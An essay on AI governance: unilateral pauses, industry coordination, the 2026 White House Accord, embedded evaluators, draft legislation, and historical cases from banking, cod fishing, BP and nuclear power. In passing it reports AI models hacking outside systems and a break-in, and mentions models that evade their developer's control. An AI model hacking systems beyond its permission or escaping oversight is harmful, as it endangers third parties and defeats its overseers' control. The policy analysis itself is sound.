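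The plan depends on a lead long enough to be useful. Alexander considers leads of two and six months, but CA23 predicts that Anthropic's will be less than a month. A developer that raced for years to gain three extra weeks of safety research could easily have lost the world more time than it gained. The developer would also have to recognise the last safe moment to stop, and developers already struggle to tell when a model has passed a threshold.

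Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a developer has options besides racing and giving up. It could stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that tried something similar lost only about 1.5 percent of its value. That does not fully answer Alexander, because the model measures lost profit, whereas he wants to keep the lead for safety research.

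Karnofsky objects that others might not take the pause seriously. Developers may spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can no longer show that a model is safe but can't convince anyone that it is dangerous. He thinks a pause then could look like a false alarm and make a later warning less credible. He accepts that pausing alone to warn others may one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to promise it in advance.

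### A rule that binds the rivals

The argument for staying ahead no longer holds if rivals have to be careful too. In the example, a rule that reduced the rival's risk from 20 to 5 percent would remove the safety benefit of the careful developer finishing first. That developer could still want to win for the money, but it could no longer argue that the world would be safer if it did.

Anthropic recognises this in its policy. It promises to delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all those close to building such models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. But it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Irving similarly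 says that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. If a red line were enforced, inspectors could supply some of the missing evidence, and penalties would give each developer a reason to trust the others to comply.

Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to help bring about such a pause. Soares thinks anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to win stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning required. Amodei has since proposed legislation.

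The argument about China would still apply if a rule covered only American companies. Governments could use it to justify weakening the rule, just as companies now use it to justify weakening their commitments. A national rule could still work while the country's lead is large. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

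Developers also have to agree on what the rule should measure. OpenAI recently published figures showing how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh welcomes as an "olive branch" because companies normally guard such data. Regulators could use these figures to limit the pace of development, but Zarkesh notes that they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may expect such a limit to favour it. Any other measure would also favour some companies over others. A developer that believes the world is safer when it leads can therefore support regulation in principle and still oppose, in good conscience, each rule that would make it lose that lead.

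## Developers who ask governments to bind them

Several developers have asked governments for rules that would limit the developers themselves. A company would not need such rules if self-interest were enough to keep it from crossing a red line, so these requests look like an admission that self-interest is not enough. How much the developers are admitting depends on whom the rules would bind and what the companies would give up to get them.

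### Ulysses and the hockey players

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, then has them tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. He knows the song will make him want to go to the Sirens, so he makes sure beforehand that he can't. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, showed that binding oneself can also change what other people do. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

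Another of Schelling's examples, from 1973, is closer to what developers are asking for. Most professional ice hockey players then went without helmets, despite the risk of a serious head injury. A player who wore one saw slightly less well and might look timid beside opponents who didn't. Yet many players would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Each wanted the rule because it would bind the others, not because he lacked willpower, and he would accept the same rule for himself in return.

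In the worked example with two developers and one red line, at a 5 percent risk of disaster, a rule that held both back would raise each developer's payoff from 2.5 to 6. A developer that bound only itself would get 0.9, because its rival would still cross. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for the rule while refusing to stop alone. At a 20 percent risk, one developer's binding commitment is enough to hold both back, because a rival that sees the commitment gets 6 by holding back and only 4 by crossing.

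A developer may ask for a rule because it wants a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, or because it is willing to hold back but doubts its rivals will. Either way, some developer would probably cross the red line without the rule, so the request is evidence that self-interest won't keep the industry as a whole from crossing it. The request is weaker evidence about the developer making it, which may think only the others need restraining. A developer may also want a rule because it would hurt rivals more than itself, in which case the request is not evidence of danger.

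### The employees' letter

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Congress did not create one, and three years later much of the industry's senior staff was asking for limits.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They explained that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

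The letter is direct testimony against harmony, the game in which every developer would hold back anyway. It doesn't show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both they face pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Developers in an assurance game lack this, because each may be willing to hold back without knowing that its rivals are too. A public list of names helps create common knowledge, though most of the people on it do not decide how fast their companies develop AI. They also asked only for the means to slow down later, which did not commit their employers to anything.

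### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
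3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately and on its own to the first step, letting outsiders watch, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. The other two steps depend on other people, so any actual slowing had to wait for an agreement.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the other companies responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and that evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz cautioned that it was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant or would follow through.

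These statements could still matter in an assurance game, but they would matter more if developers faced serious consequences for breaking them. None of the three replies included a date, a measure of speed or a way to check it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control:

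- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they agreed that their models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. The hacking provision is the closest the accord comes to a red line. The four layers specify who checks a company's models, but not which findings would make the company stop.

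The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Governments may eventually turn the measures into law under the accord's wording, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, but they could sign the accord without changing their minds because each company checks itself at its own speed.

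David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The night Amodei published his essay, Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use regulation to the companies' advantage.

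Sacks's dare is a fair test of a developer's sincerity at the 20 percent risk in the worked example, where one developer's visible commitment leads the other to hold back. At a 5 percent risk, even a sincere developer would refuse, so a refusal is not evidence of insincerity. Sacks also drew attention to the argument that slowing down lets foreign rivals catch up, which gives a sincere developer another reason to refuse.

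Self-policing also depends on executives listening to their own staff, because a company could have the first two layers of control and still ignore the results. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic began carrying out the first of Amodei's steps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in.

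Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses such ties and says that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff.

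The objection about authority is the stronger one. Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. The embarrassment of doing so, especially after such a public promise, is some deterrent, but it would be a weaker one if the evaluators were about to block a very valuable model.

The first results show that a developer can also keep evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

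That concern is legitimate because publishing a method for faster research would help rivals race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who know exactly how far apart they are may also take more risks. But the redactions leave rivals, whom the evaluators most need to reassure, dependent on METR's judgement. This problem is a little smaller because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them.

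### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Such a law could address Gyges's objection by giving evaluators powers that a company cannot withdraw.

Amodei also rejected Zuckerberg's view that companies' existing incentives are enough. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that liability alone cannot ensure safety, but that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Keeping this liability would address Shavell's concern that a company that merely follows safety rules does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

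Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

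Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for research on improving later ones. If it finished such a model every two months, the wait would take up almost a quarter of the time until the next one. Research would slow by less than that, because older models could continue the work.

The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because Anthropic gave up some of its lead by delaying. But Anthropic can reverse both measures, as it reversed its earlier promise about acceptable risk.

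| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | METR began work in October |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | Carried out, and Anthropic may extend it |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
| Four layers of control | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed, with no legal penalty |
| Common limits on speed | Developers in democratic countries | Endorsed in principle by four companies' leaders |
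| Law based on the five principles | All leading developers in the United States | Proposed |
| Coordination with China | Both states | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The measures in force bind one company or carry no penalty, while those that would bind everyone are still proposals.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

If the two bakers agreed to close on Sundays, a customer could complain that competitors had conspired to offer less. Four subscribers to AI services made a similar complaint on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

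The plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when the companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and say the coordination began to take shape with the employees' letter in July. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

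Applauding an essay falls short of making an agreement, so the claim may fail. But if the companies agreed on a speed limit, as in Amodei's second step, their good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

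Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public confidence. The two positions are compatible, since a company can improve its own safety without consulting a competitor. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

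An article in Lawfare suggests a milder remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. Such guidance would probably help companies that want to share test results more than those that want to agree on a pace of development.

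Competition law gives developers another reason to ask for regulation, so their requests are weaker evidence that self-interest is not enough to restrain them. In an assurance game, rivals who trust each other need only exchange promises. If the law forbids that exchange, they have to ask a government to act for them, even though they would have kept their promises. A request for a waiver from competition law therefore implies something different from a request for penalties, because a developer that thinks a waiver would be enough must expect the companies to keep an agreement without an enforcer. Amodei has asked for both a waiver and binding law, so he seems to doubt that talks between companies would be enough.

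### Incumbents, share prices and requests that cost nothing

Sceptics often suspect that large companies want regulation because it would burden smaller ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei, given how much he has invested in the AI race. Regulation can indeed burden smaller companies more. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

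An article in Lawfare points out that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies not working on the most advanced models. Such an exemption removes much of the advantage that regulation would give incumbents. But it has to end once a newcomer's models become dangerous, because a company with few assets has the least to lose from a disaster.

Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why the industry's leaders would call for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could hardly both ruin the leading companies and protect them. A selfish motive also doesn't make a rule bad. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence about whether the Baptists were right.

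Another suspicion is that warnings about AI are advertising for a share sale, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Anthropic published its first essay two months before its shares began trading. Amodei revealed the training delay less than two weeks after trading began, which was too late to help the initial sale, although he and his staff still benefit from a higher share price. The theory fits OpenAI less well. In an interview released the same day as the first essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI gave up a large public sale by waiting, but Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

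The most general objection is that a developer risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a law would cost a developer $10 billion but has only a 2 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of supporting it is $200 million, which the developer might recover in goodwill. If the chance rose to 50 percent, the expected cost would be $5 billion, and only a developer that really wanted the law would keep supporting it.

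Until recently, Congress was unlikely to pass the rules developers asked for. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation had largely stalled there, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI law, take control of both houses in January 2027. From then on, a developer's support for strict rules will be better evidence of whether it wants to be bound, though the White House may still resist such rules.

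A general endorsement can mean little. Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI.

### What the companies did with actual bills

A company's position on a particular bill is a better test of whether it wants to be bound than its position on regulation in general. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the AI Now Institute describes as setting basic documentation and review requirements for the largest companies and a very narrow class of models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it. OpenAI opposed it that August, 15 months after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the amended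 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

A developer may sincerely prefer federal law to state law, because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. The preference also suits developers who want to avoid regulation, as long as Congress passes no law. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set up its own fund in California that month. Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg later signed the White House Accord for their companies.

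OpenAI now argues in a blueprint for a federal framework that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and belong to democratic governments. How much a framework like this would bind a developer depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one proposal that would require a government evaluation of every leading model before release. Under that proposal, the evaluators could not block the release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without them.

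Anthropic's own draft bill caused the most trouble for its reputation. In June 2026 the company had asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported. Amodei argued the same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms:

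- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
- Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.
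- The law would override some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" matters most for red lines, because they have to stop a developer well before a disaster. In September, Amodei warned that a far more damaging version of the Hugging Face break-in could be 6 to 12 months away. To act on the break-in itself, a regulator would have had to show that the larger disaster was imminent, even though the next model might cause it.

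In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic’s draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language, for offices that had asked to see them. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything a company wants, but thought the terms of this one showed what compromise Anthropic would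 settle for.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after the backlash. Amodei's November essay was clearly stricter than the October draft. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Pressure from critics may partly explain the change. Until Anthropic publishes a revised bill, the October draft remains the most detailed record of the limits it was willing to put into law.

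### How the plan looks from China

Amodei's plan for American restraint depends on keeping China behind. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wants to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also backs three bills aimed at restraining China.

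A Chinese official could reasonably object that this asks China to accept second place in return for American caution. Every player in the hockey example wears the same helmet, whereas here one side would keep its lead and try to deny the other equipment. The offer might still be worth taking if the Chinese government feared a disaster enough, but it would be easier to accept if it limited both sides equally. Amodei could reply that China would have little reason to negotiate with a rival that had already given up its advantage.

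Chinese scientists helped to write the 2024 Beijing statement and Z.ai signed the call for red lines, so Berkowitz went too far in writing that no one in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment". But neither document has bound a Chinese developer to slow down, just as the endorsements of 12 September did not bind an American one.

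## Industries that had every reason to avoid disaster

The claim that companies will not do what could ruin them applies to any industry, so it can be tested against the history of older ones. Banks before 2008, the Newfoundland cod fishery and the oil company BP all stood to lose heavily from disasters they helped cause, each for a different reason. American nuclear operators come closest to behaving as self-interest would predict, but they changed only after a reactor had partly melted.

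### Banks that borrowed too much

Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, until 2006. He had long resisted stricter regulation because he expected lenders to protect themselves. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, he told a congressional committee that he had been mistaken to expect this and was in "a state of shocked disbelief". His admission was narrower than people often remember. When the chairman asked whether he had been wrong, he answered "partially", and he still thought that most derivatives markets were working well.

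Greenspan had trusted lenders because, in his experience, a bank's loan officers knew far more about the risks of a loan than the best regulators did. AI developers can say the same about their engineers. But expert knowledge protects a company only if it has a reason to use it. Greenspan testified that many firms turned mortgages into securities and sold them so quickly that they believed their shareholders' money was never at stake. They therefore had little incentive to check whether borrowers could pay. He now wanted the law to require such firms to keep a meaningful part of the securities they issued.

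The banks also bought many of these securities themselves with borrowed money. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by 2007 some of the five largest investment banks had $40 of assets for every $1 of their owners' money. A fall of less than 3 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out such a bank. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* cites the commission's figures for Citigroup, whose ratio rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 in 2007, or 48 to 1 including the debts it kept off its balance sheet.

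High leverage makes a bad bet attractive to a bank's owners. Suppose they put in $1 billion, the bank borrows $39 billion, and its assets are equally likely to rise or fall by 5 percent. Ignoring interest, the owners gain $2 billion if the assets rise. If the assets fall, the bank loses $2 billion, but limited liability caps the owners' loss at their $1 billion, and the lenders lose the rest. The owners therefore gain $500 million on average from a bet that is worth nothing overall.

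Lenders should have refused to finance such bets, or charged a lot to do so. Greenspan called their scrutiny of one another a central pillar of financial markets. That scrutiny failed partly because lenders could not see the danger. Rating agencies had given high ratings to bad securities, and the commission found that banks often hid their leverage in derivatives and off-balance-sheet entities.

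Pay also rewarded risk. The commission found that bonuses encouraged quick deals at every level, from mortgage brokers to boardrooms. *The Wages of Failure*, a study of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, found that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took out about $1 billion. These sums were much larger than the value of their holdings at the start, so the executives came out well ahead despite the collapse of their firms. The study therefore disputes the popular account that pay cannot have tempted the bankers because they lost fortunes in the collapse. They would probably have been richer still if the banks had survived, so they had no reason to want them to fail.

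Cautious banks risked losing business to competitors. In July 2007 Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Executives were also unaware of some risks. Prince later told the commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. A bank cannot weigh a danger its chief executive has not noticed, which is the problem with premise 4 of the argument from self-interest.

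The harm to everyone else was far larger than the banks' losses. By the commission's count, about four million American families lost their homes and nearly $11 trillion of household wealth disappeared. Lehman's owners had about $22 billion to lose, one five-hundredth of the loss in household wealth.

The commission wrote that people had relied on "instincts for self-preservation" to keep large financial firms from taking fatal risks. Its ten members disagreed about the causes of the crisis and produced three separate reports, which speakers complained about at the hearing recorded in House Committee on Financial Services' *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011). *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011) rejected both too little regulation and too much as explanations. The majority said that regulators already had ample power and chose not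 to use it. The crisis is therefore better evidence against relying on self-interest than in favour of any particular regulation. Christopher Cox, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission and testified beside Greenspan, said that voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates "does not work", a lesson that bears on the voluntary White House Accord.

### Cod that belonged to nobody

Crews fishing for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador needed the stock to last, but no single crew had much reason to leave fish in the sea. Suppose that each tonne left behind adds two tonnes to future catches. A crew that takes one-thousandth of the total catch would give up a tonne now and get back 2 kilograms later, because other crews would catch the rest.

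*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for Canada's parliament, reports that for a century before 1950, boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious decline. Then large trawlers arrived, most of them foreign and many able to freeze fish on board. The catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen to 139,000 by 1978.

Canada responded in 1977 by taking control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. One government could now limit most of the catch, which should have removed much of the temptation to overfish. But it needed to know how many fish there were. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that scientists estimated the stock largely from the catches of commercial trawlers. Officials took easily filled quotas as a sign that cod were plentiful. Sonar and better nets let trawlers keep finding the remaining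 shoals, however, so catches stayed high while the stock shrank.

Fishers in small boats near the shore reported that cod were becoming fewer and smaller, but government scientists disregarded them. In 1989 an internal review found that the fisheries department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100 percent. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, cautioned that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the cod collapse against the data, but the department had clearly been too optimistic. In January 1989 its scientists said the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to meet the government's own target.

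The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, partly to "minimize job losses". In 1990 an independent panel under Leslie Harris called for an immediate reduction in fishing. The government accepted most of the panel's recommendations but refused to cut that year's quota any further.

| Year | Quota (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
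| 1990 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | 190,000 | 150,000 |

By 1991 the quota was well above what the boats were catching, so it no longer limited them much. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. In 1962 the stock had included 1.6 million tonnes of cod old enough to breed, but now only 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes of them were left.

Some people blamed the cod collapse on seals, cold water or foreign boats instead of Canadian quotas. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no drop in the number of young cod joining the stock, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 percent. This counts against the theory that too few young fish were surviving. Foreign boats did catch some of the cod just outside the 200-mile limit, and Canada struggled to measure how much. For 1991, European fleets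 reported catching about 40 percent less than Canadian surveillance estimated.

The Harris panel suggested that Canada consider joining the overfishing outside the limit. It reasoned that Canadian boats could do no more harm there than European ones were already doing, and that lower profits might persuade the Europeans to accept enforcement. A developer that crosses a red line because its rivals will cross it anyway similarly assumes that it can do no more harm than they will.

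The government had planned to close the fishery for two years, but it did not end the moratorium until 2024. In June 2026 it raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes and said that the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since 1992 (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The new quota is still less than a quarter of the 1988 quota (Forward, *In cod we trust*, 2026). The campaign document *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod* argues that the stock looks healthy only because officials changed the benchmark, and that it would still be in the critical zone under the old one.

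The collapse is a warning for supporters of red lines as well as for people who trust self-interest. Canada legally limited fishing, but officials set the limit too high because their measurements were poor and because a lower limit would have immediately put people out of work.

### A blowout that BP could have afforded to prevent

BP had a stronger reason to be careful than banks or fishing crews, because it would itself have to pay for most of the damage from an accident. On 20 April 2010, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The disaster cost BP more than $65 billion.

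BP's well was nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, and the rig cost about $1 million a day. A presidential commission found that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time. For example, computer modelling had indicated that the well needed 21 centralisers, which hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can seal the space around it. BP used six, and one of its engineers wrote in an email that it would "probably be fine".

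On the morning of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP sent home a crew that had come to test the cement. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken around half a day, for a total cost of roughly $600,000. The disaster cost BP $65 billion, so the test was worth running if it reduced the chance of disaster by even one in 100,000. It might not have found the fault, but running it was in BP's own interest.

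That evening the crew checked whether the well was sealed by reducing the pressure inside it. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero but climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Some of the crew explained this as a harmless effect of the heavy fluid above. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, which showed no pressure, and BP's supervisors accepted that result. Four months earlier, another crew working for Transocean, the rig's owner, had nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea after a similar test reassured them. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but nobody passed them on to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

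The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to describe how people come to accept a warning sign that has not yet led to harm. Drilling companies can make the same mistake with small shortcuts. If a shortcut causes a disaster once in 2,000 times, a company can take it 1,000 times and still have a 61 percent chance of never seeing one. Its engineers will then have long experience suggesting that the shortcut is safe. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work.

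BP's share price halved within about ten weeks of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The company survived because it had enough assets to sell to pay what it owed. US law capped an oil company's liability for economic damage at $75 million in most cases, on top of clean-up costs, but BP waived the cap. A small company with the same well probably couldn't have paid the damages.

The Macondo disaster is harder to reconcile with the argument from self-interest than the banking crisis is. A defender of the argument can say that bankers took risks because other people would pay for the losses. But BP paid most of the costs of Macondo, and the precautions were cheap. BP failed to recognize the danger, and a larger penalty would have done little to correct that unless it had also changed how BP's staff read the warnings.

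### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The reactor building kept most of the radioactive material from escaping, and nobody died. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and its operators had made a similar mistake without serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not.

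The accident hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily closed other reactors of the same design, and every operator knew that a worse accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how the institute changed an industry whose earlier safety practices he found appalling. Its peer inspections worked roughly as follows:

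1. Every year or two, a team that included experienced staff on loan from other operators spent about two weeks at a plant.
2. The team watched people work, as well as reading their records, and discussed the problems it found with the plant's managers.
3. INPO gave the plant a grade and sent its report to the company's chief executive, but kept it from the public.
4. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned how one another's plants had performed.

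The inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like, and confidentiality encouraged staff to speak frankly. The meeting put pressure on executives whose plants had done badly, since their peers had a direct interest in seeing them improve. INPO also collected reports of mishaps and sent the lessons to every plant, so other plants were more likely to hear of a warning like the one from Davis-Besse.

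Insurance strengthened the inspectors' position. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that the federal Price-Anderson Act had made the operators each other's insurers, and calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". This was somewhat exaggerated in 1979, when an accident at one plant could cost the owners of the others at most $5 million per reactor under the law. But the operators soon set up their own mutual insurer, which gave each of them a larger stake in the others' safety. Devanney notes that INPO membership was voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

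Devanney also considers INPO's inspectors far more competent than the government's. He may be right, but the case of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that competence was not enough. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its owner changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after that government order, when INPO judged the company's recovery plan inadequate and took its complaints to the board, and the senior executives left.

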